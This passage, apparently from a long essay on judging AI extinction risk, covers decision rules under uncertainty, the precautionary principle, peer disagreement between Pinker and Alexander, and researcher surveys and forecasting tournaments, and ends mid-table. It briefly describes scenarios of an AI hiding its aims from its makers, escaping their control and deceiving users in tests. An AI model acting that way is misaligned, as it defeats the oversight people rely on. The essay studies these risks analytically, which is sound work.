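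All of these results depend on halting being safe. Cowen would reject that assumption, and so would anyone who thinks humanity might need AI to survive a pandemic or another disaster. Suppose we add a fourth state in which humanity dies out without AI's help. In that state, the values are 100 for racing, 80 for pacing, and −1,000 for halting.

Now every option could end in −1,000, so maximin gives a three-way tie. Halting has a maximum regret of 1,100, because racing would have yielded 100 in the new state. The maximum regret is still 1,080 for racing and 1,010 for pacing, so a person using minimax regret now paces. Under the Hurwicz rule, the options differ only in their best outcomes, so anyone with an α above zero races. The next table also includes the rule of treating all states as equally likely.

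| Rule | With three states | With four states |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Halt | Pace |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Halt | Race |
| Equal probabilities | Halt | Pace |

Adding a line to the list could lead a person using any of these rules to stop favouring a halt, even if they had learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. If they then decided that the other disaster would leave a few survivors, and scored it at −900, both maximin and minimax regret would favour halting again.

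So the result depends on which states are listed, and someone has to choose them. Leaving out a state is equivalent to giving it a probability of zero. Maximin and minimax regret give every listed state full weight, however unlikely it is, so Pascal's mugger could change the result by adding a state of his own. If the list included an asteroid strike that would kill everyone whatever people did about AI, maximin would always rank the options equally.

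Treating the states as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people split "unsafe" into "unsafe because the AI deceives its makers" and "unsafe because it obeys the wrong person". The list now has five states but describes the same dangers. With equal probabilities, halting now beats pacing. Alexander raises this objection to counting the aliens' possible motives.

People can still use such tables to see what they disagree about. Someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to pace it may agree about AI and differ only on whether humanity can survive without it. Comparing the evidence about pandemics or nuclear war would then be more useful than arguing about minimax regret. But that would mean judging how likely those disasters are, which requires at least rough probabilities.

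### A range in place of a number

Someone who can't defend a single probability may be able to defend a range of them, known as an imprecise probability. If the same option is best under every probability in that range, she doesn't need to settle on a single number.

In the original table, racing gains 10 points over pacing if AI is safe by default and loses 1,080 if AI is safe only with care. Racing is therefore better only if AI is more than 108 times as likely to be safe by default as to need care, and hardly anyone could justify that much confidence. Adding the state in which humanity needs AI makes little difference, since racing gains only 20 points there. On these payoffs, sceptics and pessimists should both prefer pacing to racing, even if they disagree widely about p(doom).

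Choosing between pacing and halting is harder. Suppose someone thinks the two safe states are equally likely and puts the chance that AI is unsafe between 1 and 20 percent. Pacing has an expected value of 74 at 1 percent and −132 at 20 percent, compared with 10 for halting. Her range includes the break-even probability of about 6.9 percent, so it doesn't settle the choice. Some philosophers would say she may choose either option. Others would have her choose the option whose lowest expected value is higher, which is halting. If she could narrow her range to between 1 and 5 percent, pacing would be better throughout.

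Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where the range came from. People would have to defend its ends, and someone who wanted a halt could get one by raising the upper end a little. At the extreme, a person who accepts every possible probability and compares the lowest expected values is back to using maximin. But it's much easier to show that a risk is below 7 percent than that it is exactly 2 percent. When the decision depends on only one threshold, a government may only need to know which side of it the risk is on.

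### Sunstein's objection to precaution

Most governments that regulate uncertain dangers don't use these formal rules, and many rely instead on some version of the precautionary principle. The usual version is mild. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment it covers only cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a new technology to show that it is safe.

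Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the human right to life together with the principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, but according to Druzin and colleagues, scientists generally accept that it isn't zero. That is a very weak test, which the particle collider near Geneva would also have met. Lawyers still argue about what the principle requires, so a government could accept the obligation and choose very weak rules.

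The mild version is a good answer to the safe uncertainty fallacy. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that governments facing uncertainty are tempted to put off acting, and that delay has risks of its own. But the mild version only rules out one excuse for doing nothing, and gives no guidance on how much a government should do.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong version can't guide anyone. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that every course, including doing nothing, carries serious risks, so a principle against taking them forbids every course. A regulator who demands years of tests for a new medicine protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They may vividly imagine a new drug's side effects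 and never think about the patients who would have died without it.

The table with four states shows the same problem. If halting can also end in disaster, every option might destroy humanity, and someone who refuses to take that risk cannot choose any of them. A worried person can easily picture AI escaping control, and an enthusiast can picture a pandemic that AI would have stopped, so either could call their own preference precautionary.

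Defenders of the principle can reasonably answer, as the philosopher Daniel Steel does, that people should apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of a precaution as to the danger it is meant to prevent. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule out AI, it's also enough to rule out a halt, so that standard is too low to be useful. A higher standard might count the danger from AI and exclude the danger of going without it, or the reverse. This avoids the paralysis, though people then have to argue about how strong the evidence is on each side.

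Sunstein keeps a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can make sense to use maximin and eliminate that outcome. People still have to consider what they would give up and whether the precaution creates grave dangers of its own. His 2020 article *Maximin* calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general. He also says it's hard to apply when removing a danger would mean giving up very large gains. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of extraordinary benefits. He calls these "miracles" and treats them as a mirror image of the worst cases.

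AI doom is the kind of catastrophe Sunstein has in mind, at least for people who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can defend a probability for it. His principle could support outside testing of new models, which costs little and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A long worldwide halt is much harder to defend. Its supporters would have to show that humanity could do without AI's help for that long, and that the cures people might miss are not one of Sunstein's miracles.

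## Whether informed people can reasonably reach different probabilities

People who disagree about AI doom often call one another irrational. Someone who puts the probability at 25 percent may think a colleague at 0.1 percent hasn't faced the evidence, while the colleague may think the first person has been frightened by stories. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether people can share their evidence, reason well, and still disagree so widely.

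### One body of evidence, two estimates

The philosopher Richard Feldman coined the term "uniqueness thesis" for the idea that a body of evidence supports only one degree of belief in a given claim. Permissivists think it can support more than one. Suppose Mei puts p(doom) at 25 percent and Omar puts it at 0.1 percent. They mean the same outcome over the same period, and each has read everything the other has. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one of them has made a mistake, though it may be an innocent one.

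Roger White defends uniqueness with an example about pills. If the evidence permitted both estimates, Mei could take a pill that gave her one of them at random, and her belief would be reasonable either way. But hardly anyone would trust a belief they knew had come from a pill, so White thinks permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary.

Permissivists can answer that Mei's estimate isn't random, because it follows from where she started. Suppose she and Omar both think the agent break-outs of 2026 were three times as likely if AI doom is coming as if it isn't. Each should triple their odds. Mei started at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, so she is now at 1 to 3, which is 25 percent. Omar started at 1 in 3,000 and is now at about 1 in 1,000. Neither has misread the news, and they can't tell from it whose starting point was better. A defender of uniqueness has to say there is one correct starting point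 for a technology without precedent, and nobody has shown how to find it.

*Rational Disagreement Defended* (2010) argues that even people who know they share all their reasons may rationally think their evidence differs. For example, an argument for doom might strike Mei as sound and Omar as a clever trick, and each person's impression would be part of their evidence.

The American political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase "burdens of judgment" for the reasons reasonable people disagree. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, important concepts are vague, and everyone judges in light of their own experience. Rawls was thinking mainly of moral and religious disagreements, but these burdens all affect forecasts of AI doom. A programmer who has spent 30 years watching ambitious software fail will probably hear a prediction of superintelligence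 differently from one who has only worked with recent models.

The burdens explain how careful people come to disagree, but they don't show that both estimates are equally well supported. Someone who accepts the uniqueness thesis can still call Omar reasonable in the sense that he did his best with a very hard question.

### What a peer's disagreement should change

Mei and Omar also have to decide what to do once they learn of each other's estimates. Suppose they are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally informed and equally good at judging such questions. Conciliationists think each should move towards the other's estimate. David Christensen's example is a group of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that everyone owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become about as confident in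 $45 as in $43.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends giving a peer's judgement the same weight as one's own. He imagines two friends who watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. Neither has reason to think she is the better judge. If one of them could be 70 percent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many races she could conclude that she was a much better judge, without ever checking a result. Elga finds this absurd, even if she really had judged the races better.

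Thomas Kelly (2006), by contrast, argues in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that disagreement is not a good reason to change one's original view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), part of his reasoning is that a peer's opinion is a result of the evidence, so adding it to the evidence counts the same evidence twice. On this view, if Omar's low estimate rests on the history of earlier technologies, and Mei has already considered that history, she learns nothing new about AI from his estimate.

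But a competent person's dissent gives her reason to check whether she has judged the history badly. *Persistent disagreement* warns that people who can easily dismiss their peers lose a way of finding their own mistakes. Kelly (2010) moved to a middle position, in which peers' opinions count alongside the original evidence.

Elga admits that the equal weight view might require people to suspend judgement about nearly everything interesting, since most have intelligent friends who disagree with them about politics, philosophy and much else. Suspending judgement about AI also wouldn't spare anyone a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for her patient. She can suspend belief, but the patient goes without surgery while she does. A government that can't decide whether a training run is dangerous likewise allows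 the run in the meantime.

### Splitting the difference between 25 percent and 0.1 percent

Peers at 70 and 30 percent can simply meet at 50. Mei and Omar have a harder problem, because there is more than one way to meet in the middle. The plain average of 25 and 0.1 percent is about 12.5 percent. They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Mei's odds are 1 to 3 and Omar's are 1 to 999, so the result is

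√(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 1/55

Odds of 1 to 55 are a probability of about 1.8 percent. The $20 trillion halt in the earlier example broke even at 4 percent, so it is worth its cost under the plain average but not under the geometric mean. The table shows how the results of the two methods differ as Omar's estimate changes and Mei's stays at 25 percent.

| Omar's estimate | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
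|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 12.55% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.06% |

The plain average can never fall below half of Mei's estimate, however low Omar's is. Using it makes sense if she thinks one of the two numbers is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. An even chance of 25 percent or 0.1 percent works out to 12.55 percent overall. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both numbers are rough, and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

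The geometric mean also gives the same result whether Mei and Omar combine their estimates before or after they learn something, while the ordinary average doesn't. Suppose a new report doubles both their odds. Their estimates rise to 40 and 0.2 percent, which average 20.1 percent. If they had averaged first and then doubled the odds, they would have reached 22.3 percent. This favours the geometric mean, but it doesn't show that 1.8 percent is correct. Elga says that equal weight doesn't generally mean averaging two people's probabilities, since someone may be a peer on one question and not on another. Two people who agreed to conciliate could therefore still disagree about the halt.

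### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

This is much harder with real people, as the exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026 shows. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks most of the scenarios are "preposterous". When Alexander challenged him to a debate, Pinker declined partly because he considers debates with an audience vote a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs and depends on who buys tickets. He suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth.

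Their main disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker objects that pessimists treat it as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to humans and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting, however well it reasons.

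Alexander answers that his case needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent," in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He thinks later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no convincing reason for that to happen just below human ability. He also argues that intelligence is more general than Pinker allows. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Across generations of AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

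Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving. Pinker's point about observation is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what a very intelligent system could do with its intelligence. Alexander cites the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but that model didn't need a laboratory. An AI trying to build a new weapon might need many experiments, and people might notice them. But a system could do enormous harm with knowledge that people already have, so the need for experiments limits the danger without removing it.

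### What failed predictions are evidence of

Alexander also uses Pinker's past predictions against him. According to Alexander, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 both took part in an argument about whether larger models would overcome simple failures, such as miscounting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected that they would and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that models at the time couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

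A poor record of forecasting AI's abilities is fair evidence against someone's judgement, even by Elga's strict standard. He doesn't let people dismiss a peer merely for disagreeing, but he lets them use information that is independent of the disagreement. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you disagree about who won a race on a hot day, you may trust your own judgement more. A forecasting record is also independent, because anyone can check it without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

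In his November essay, Pinker divides extinction by AI into six steps. Someone has to build a superhuman AI that can invent extraordinary weapons. The AI has to adopt the aim of killing everyone, hide this from its makers and escape their control, and obtain the physical means to kill more than eight billion people. It then has to overcome resistance from armies, health services and other AIs, and carry out the plan without a fatal mistake. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 percent for the overall chance to be 30 percent, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.3.

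If Mei and Omar each assigned a single probability to all of these steps, hers would be about 79 percent and his about 32 percent. If Omar then accepted that he had badly underestimated AI's abilities and raised the first step to 90 percent, his estimate of extinction would rise only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Most of his disagreement with Mei would be about what a superhuman AI would want and whether people could stop it, and Pinker's failed predictions are little evidence about either question.

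A fair comparison would also include Alexander's misses. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Pinker points out that its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year at the time, though their median forecasts were later. In the version that ends badly, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against their forecast of AI's progress more than against their fear of extinction.

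### One story, or many ways to fail

Pinker has objected to long chains of assumptions for years. In 2023 he wrote that such reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*). Vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, so he is right to be suspicious of the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a chemical spray triggers a dozen secret biological weapons.

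But extinction could happen in many ways, so the chance of one story isn't the chance of extinction. An AI might kill people as a side effect of its industry, as in a story by Soares and Yudkowsky that Pinker himself mentions, in which waste heat boils the oceans. The steps also depend on one another. A system that could invent new weapons and fool its makers would be more likely than usual to obtain factories, so the probability of each later step should assume that the earlier ones have happened. AI doom also includes a permanent loss of control, which wouldn't require an AI to find every survivor in a bunker.

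Soares and Yudkowsky would apply the calculation to survival instead, because they think survival needs everything to go right. It might require that researchers learn to align superintelligence, that the leading companies all use what they learn, and that nobody steals a dangerous model or orders an obedient one to do something terrible. If there were six such requirements, each with an 82 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 30 percent. Multiplying steps therefore can't settle the matter by itself. Mei and Omar would first have to agree on whether safety or disaster needs more things to happen, and people defending themselves also have many chances to succeed.

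### Could either be the other's peer?

Elga answers the worry about suspending judgement on everything by arguing that people rarely count their opponents in messy disputes as peers. McGlynn (2007) describes Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who hold opposite political views and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education but thinks she is wrong about many related moral questions. So even before they discuss abortion, Ann expects Beth to be the one who is mistaken.

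Pinker and Alexander are in much the same position as Ann and Beth. Pinker thinks Alexander misunderstands what intelligence is, and Alexander thinks Pinker has misunderstood it at every stage since 2019. Each can use the related disagreements to discount the other. This reasoning is somewhat suspect, because either side can use it, and it implies that the more two people disagree about, the less they have to learn from each other. The related questions are more useful when somebody can check the answers, as with the trophies.

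Other things could make one of them better placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Pinker has spent his career studying how minds work. Alexander is a psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for many years and helped write a detailed forecast. Extra years on a subject usually improve a person's judgement, but they can also make it harder to admit a mistake, and both men have defended their positions before a large audience. An engineer who works with unreleased models may know things that neither man does, although she could make her evidence more useful by publishing it.

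Nobody can add all this up precisely. The encyclopedia suggests that this may not matter, because people who have no good reason to think either side is better placed should probably respond as they would to a peer. The two men are probably not exactly equally well placed, but a reader who knows neither man's work well and can't judge their arguments can't tell which of them is better placed, and should therefore probably end up somewhere between them.

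### A bad argument and an unreasonable estimate

Alexander also complains in his letter that Pinker's public writing on AI has been "dishonorable". In an earlier post on X, he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who say, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that he had never publicly criticised Alexander and had mainly contributed arguments. He apologised for any unintended offence and added that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person.

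This complaint is about how someone argued, not whether their estimate is reasonable. Dismissing AI doom because mostly men worry about it would be a terrible argument, but a p(doom) of 0.1 percent might still be right for other reasons. Someone could also treat every opponent fairly and still arrive at a very poor estimate. Omar can tell Mei that her estimate is 250 times too high while accusing her only of making a mistake.

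How people conduct a debate matters a little in deciding who is a peer. A person who mostly discusses her opponents' motives may not have thought much about their arguments, which would be a reason to give her estimate less weight. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is sound, though it's hard to call a scenario preposterous without suggesting something about those who believe it. Alexander's remark that Pinker is "just being stubborn" is about Pinker's character rather than superintelligence, and neither man's remark should change anyone's p(doom).

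### Arguments that people went looking for

The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that people have searched much harder for arguments that AI will cause doom than for arguments that it won't. People who find the danger convincing may spend years working on it, meet others who agree, and pass on the best arguments they find, while people who are unconvinced usually work on something else. Sempere also finds it suspicious that people's estimates of the risk tend to rise after they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people worried about AI live.

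Suppose that a determined search would turn up a persuasive argument for some danger 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Finding such an argument should multiply a person's odds that the danger is real by only 90 / 80, or 1.125. Someone who starts at 5 percent and finds ten independent arguments like this should end up at about 15 percent. If she didn't know about the search and took each argument to double the odds, she would end up at 98 percent. The arguments may well depend on one another, in which case even 15 percent is too high.

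The same caution applies to reassuring arguments. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, industry insiders and political groups promoted the claim that worries about AI are a paid influence campaign. Johnston grants that many groups warning about AI are also well funded. AI companies also have a commercial reason to spread reassurance, and people who think AI doom is nearly certain seldom apply to work for them. Outside the Bay Area, many people find the idea too strange to discuss, which makes it easy to repeat a quick rebuttal that nobody has tested.

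Alexander argues that the warnings are not a corporate plot, because the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't answer Sempere, because sincere people can still have heard a one-sided selection of arguments. People who already believed in very powerful AI were also more likely to found AI companies.

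So selection gives readers a reason to give less weight to the number of arguments they have heard for either side, but it doesn't show which side is right. It's also a reason not to treat the opinions of a hundred people who learned about AI from the same few essays as independent. Readers would do better to ask how strong the best argument is and whether its opponents have seriously tried to answer it, though that takes much longer than counting.

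### How much evidence is enough?

Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about whether they have enough evidence to act. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough whenever they accept a hypothesis, because no amount of evidence makes it certain. How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company testing a drug for a poisonous ingredient should therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety than a factory checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

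Suppose two officials both put p(doom) at 2 percent. One thinks a halt would cost $20 trillion and break even at a p(doom) of 4 percent, so she would support it if new evidence slightly more than doubled her odds. The other thinks it would cost $100 trillion and break even at 20 percent, so he needs evidence about 12 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. He might seem to be ignoring a warning that persuaded his colleague, even though it led them both to the same new probability.

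Critics of Rudner answered that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Heather Douglas argues that values also affect an earlier step, when researchers decide what to record. She describes studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling doubtful cases cancerous could lead to overregulation of the chemical, while calling them harmless could leave people exposed to it.

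Tests of AI models can involve similar choices. Suppose researchers watch a model perform 1,000 tasks and find that it clearly deceives its users in 10 and may deceive them in another 40. They could report a deception rate of 1 percent or 5 percent. A worried researcher could choose 5 percent in good faith because missing real deception would be dangerous. But if a government then set a low threshold for action for the same reason, it would count the danger twice, as someone does when she raises her p(doom) because extinction would be awful. The researchers could prevent this by reporting the 10 clear cases and the 40 doubtful ones separately.

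### When the probabilities needn't match

Mei and Omar don't always need to settle this. They should both support a precaution if its break-even probability is below both of their estimates, and both oppose it if that probability is above both. In either case, how they would average their estimates makes no difference. The costs and effects in this table are again invented, and humanity's survival is still worth $1 quadrillion.

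| Precaution | Break-even probability | Mei, at 25% | Omar, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of research that removes 1% of the risk | 0.01% | Supports it | Supports it |
| $20 trillion halt that removes half of the risk | 4% | Supports it | Opposes it |
| $200 trillion halt that removes half of the risk | 40% | Opposes it | Opposes it |

For the $20 trillion halt, they still have to argue about the probability, because 4 percent lies between their estimates. The asymmetry argument can't settle that disagreement, since the formula already includes the enormous loss.

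People may disagree about how much of the risk safety research would remove, so their break-even probabilities may differ. They can still agree to support the research, perhaps for different reasons, if each person's p(doom) is above their own break-even probability. Someone who expects the research to prevent ordinary cyberattacks as well as extinction counts an extra benefit, so she may support it even with a very low p(doom).

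Something like this may be true of Pinker and Alexander. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that judges their exchange in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. They could support many of the same safety tests even though Pinker, as Robbins quotes him, calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". But Robbins also portrays Alexander as wanting limits on computing power, and a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Pinker would have to think extinction much more likely than he does to consider such a ban justified.

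## What studies of the disagreement have found

Researchers have run surveys and forecasting tournaments and analysed hundreds of podcast interviews to find out how common Pinker's and Alexander's views are and what the two sides disagree about.

### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. She and her colleagues ran the latest round in 2024 and published the results in 2026. They questioned 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Alexander reports that over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 percent or more, and that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

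If over half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent, the median was at least 10 percent. In the 2023 round it was 5 percent on the most quoted question, so researchers may have become more worried. But the wording of the question can make as much difference. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave each respondent one of three versions. The median was 5 percent for AI causing such an outcome at any time, and also for AI causing it within the next hundred years. It was 10 percent for people's inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the more specific wording seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. A move from 5 to 10 percent between two surveys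 is therefore weak evidence that researchers changed their minds.

The mean answer is also much higher than the median. Kestin and Soares, who used the same question with their Harvard audience, note that the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Five people who answered 1, 2, 5, 15 and 58 percent would have the same median and mean. A journalist can therefore accurately report either that the typical researcher puts the chance of AI doom at 5 percent or that researchers put it at 16 percent on average.

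Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. This partly answers the objection, but someone who has never considered the question may still find 0.001 percent an odd answer to give and write 1 or 5 percent instead.

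### Who replies

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent of those they reached took part. If worried people were keener to reply, the results would exaggerate the worry. Suppose half of those who replied gave at least 10 percent, but only a quarter of the others would have done so. The true share would then be

(0.15 × 50) + (0.85 × 25) ≈ 29 percent

Grace has several reasons to think the bias is smaller than this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The team paid people to take part, and 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women were about a third less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also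 less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of doom, so their lower response rate made the results less alarming.

Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI doom. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, many of the answers are probably first impressions, which makes the survey less useful. Grace acknowledges this and treats the figures as rough estimates that call for a more careful investigation. They do refute the claim that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously.

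Another large survey seems to point the other way. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 researchers and concluded that they mostly aren't concerned about that threat. Grace criticises the survey for its 4 percent response rate and for apparently discarding a fifth of the completed answers. Both results could be right. A researcher who puts the chance of doom at 5 percent and thinks a flood of misinformation is almost certain could easily say that misinformation concerns her more.

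Who is asked affects the answers far more than the wording does. Before Soares spoke at his Harvard event, the audience's median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the figure for AI researchers on nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference mainly to who chose to attend, and also to small changes in the question and AI progress since 2023.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of asking 241 language models from 33 developers Grace's question, five times each. The typical answer was 10%. The models learned from human writing, including many reports about surveys like Grace's, so their answers shouldn't be counted as 241 more opinions. They may be a fair summary of what people have published.

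*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The question was about precaution, and some of those in favour may have a p(doom) of only a few percent.

### Forecasters against experts

AI researchers know about AI, but most have no forecasting record. Superforecasters have been unusually accurate in predicting elections, wars and other events a few months or years ahead. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and some experts on particular dangers. It rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other.

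According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The advances in AI that happened after the tournament surprised both groups, the superforecasters much more than the experts. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts had given those advances an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so both groups had less evidence than forecasters have now.

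This counts in favour of the more worried group, but it is easy to overstate. Scoring only the events that happened favours anyone who expects a lot to happen, and a person who gave every advance a probability of 100 percent would get a perfect score. The AI questions also weren't independent, since one unexpected burst of progress could settle them all in the same direction.

Suppose someone in 2022 trusted the two groups equally, and so put extinction by 2100 halfway between their estimates, at about 1.7 percent. The experts gave what happened about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If she treats all the AI questions as one big surprise, she should now trust the experts 2.5 times as much, which raises her estimate to

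(2.5 × 3 + 1 × 0.38) / 3.5 ≈ 2.3 percent

Even if she ignored the superforecasters, her estimate would rise only to 3 percent, below the 4 percent at which the $20 trillion halt breaks even. Narayanan and Kapoor would also object that accuracy in forecasting AI's test scores may not carry over to forecasting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the organisers found no clear link, across the whole tournament, between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on existential risk.

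Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress in AI's abilities. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when an AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters therefore no longer expect slower progress than experts do on this milestone. If they still have a much lower p(doom) than experts, slower expected progress can't be the whole reason.

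### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After the tournament, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive experiment. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together to find out why, a method called adversarial collaboration. The results came out in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) later presented them in a journal. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the 11 worried participants were all experts in the field.

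The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. Neither side moved far towards the other. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement among informed people in general. With 11 people on each side, a few stubborn participants could also have a large effect on the result. But ignorance of the other side's case is an unlikely explanation for the outcome, since the participants had spent weeks discussing it.

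The two groups were much closer when asked whether AI would do humanity severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. So the sceptics saw a substantial risk from AI, which their figure of 0.12 percent alone doesn't show. They seem to have expected things to happen more slowly than the worried group did, and to have thought that most bad futures would leave people alive.

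Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traces the remaining gap to disagreements about AI's long-term future and the burden of proof. A sceptic may start from the fact that human extinction has never happened and want strong evidence before putting its probability far above zero. A worried person may start by assuming that building something more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise. Each starting point makes the other side's evidence look weak, and neither is a finding about AI. Mei's and Omar's starting odds differ in much the same way.

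### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies disagreement using the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often turn to AI. Two language models each broke down the guests' remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the two versions and settled the result. The models also filled in premises that a guest's argument needed but left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

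Koçak and colleagues paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to find the claims on which each pair of arguments clashed, and to separate the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

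Koçak and colleagues compared the root disagreements with the premises people used to see which kinds of claim are especially likely to lead to disagreement. If 29 percent of the premises are about causes, one might expect about 29 percent of the disagreements to be too.

| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
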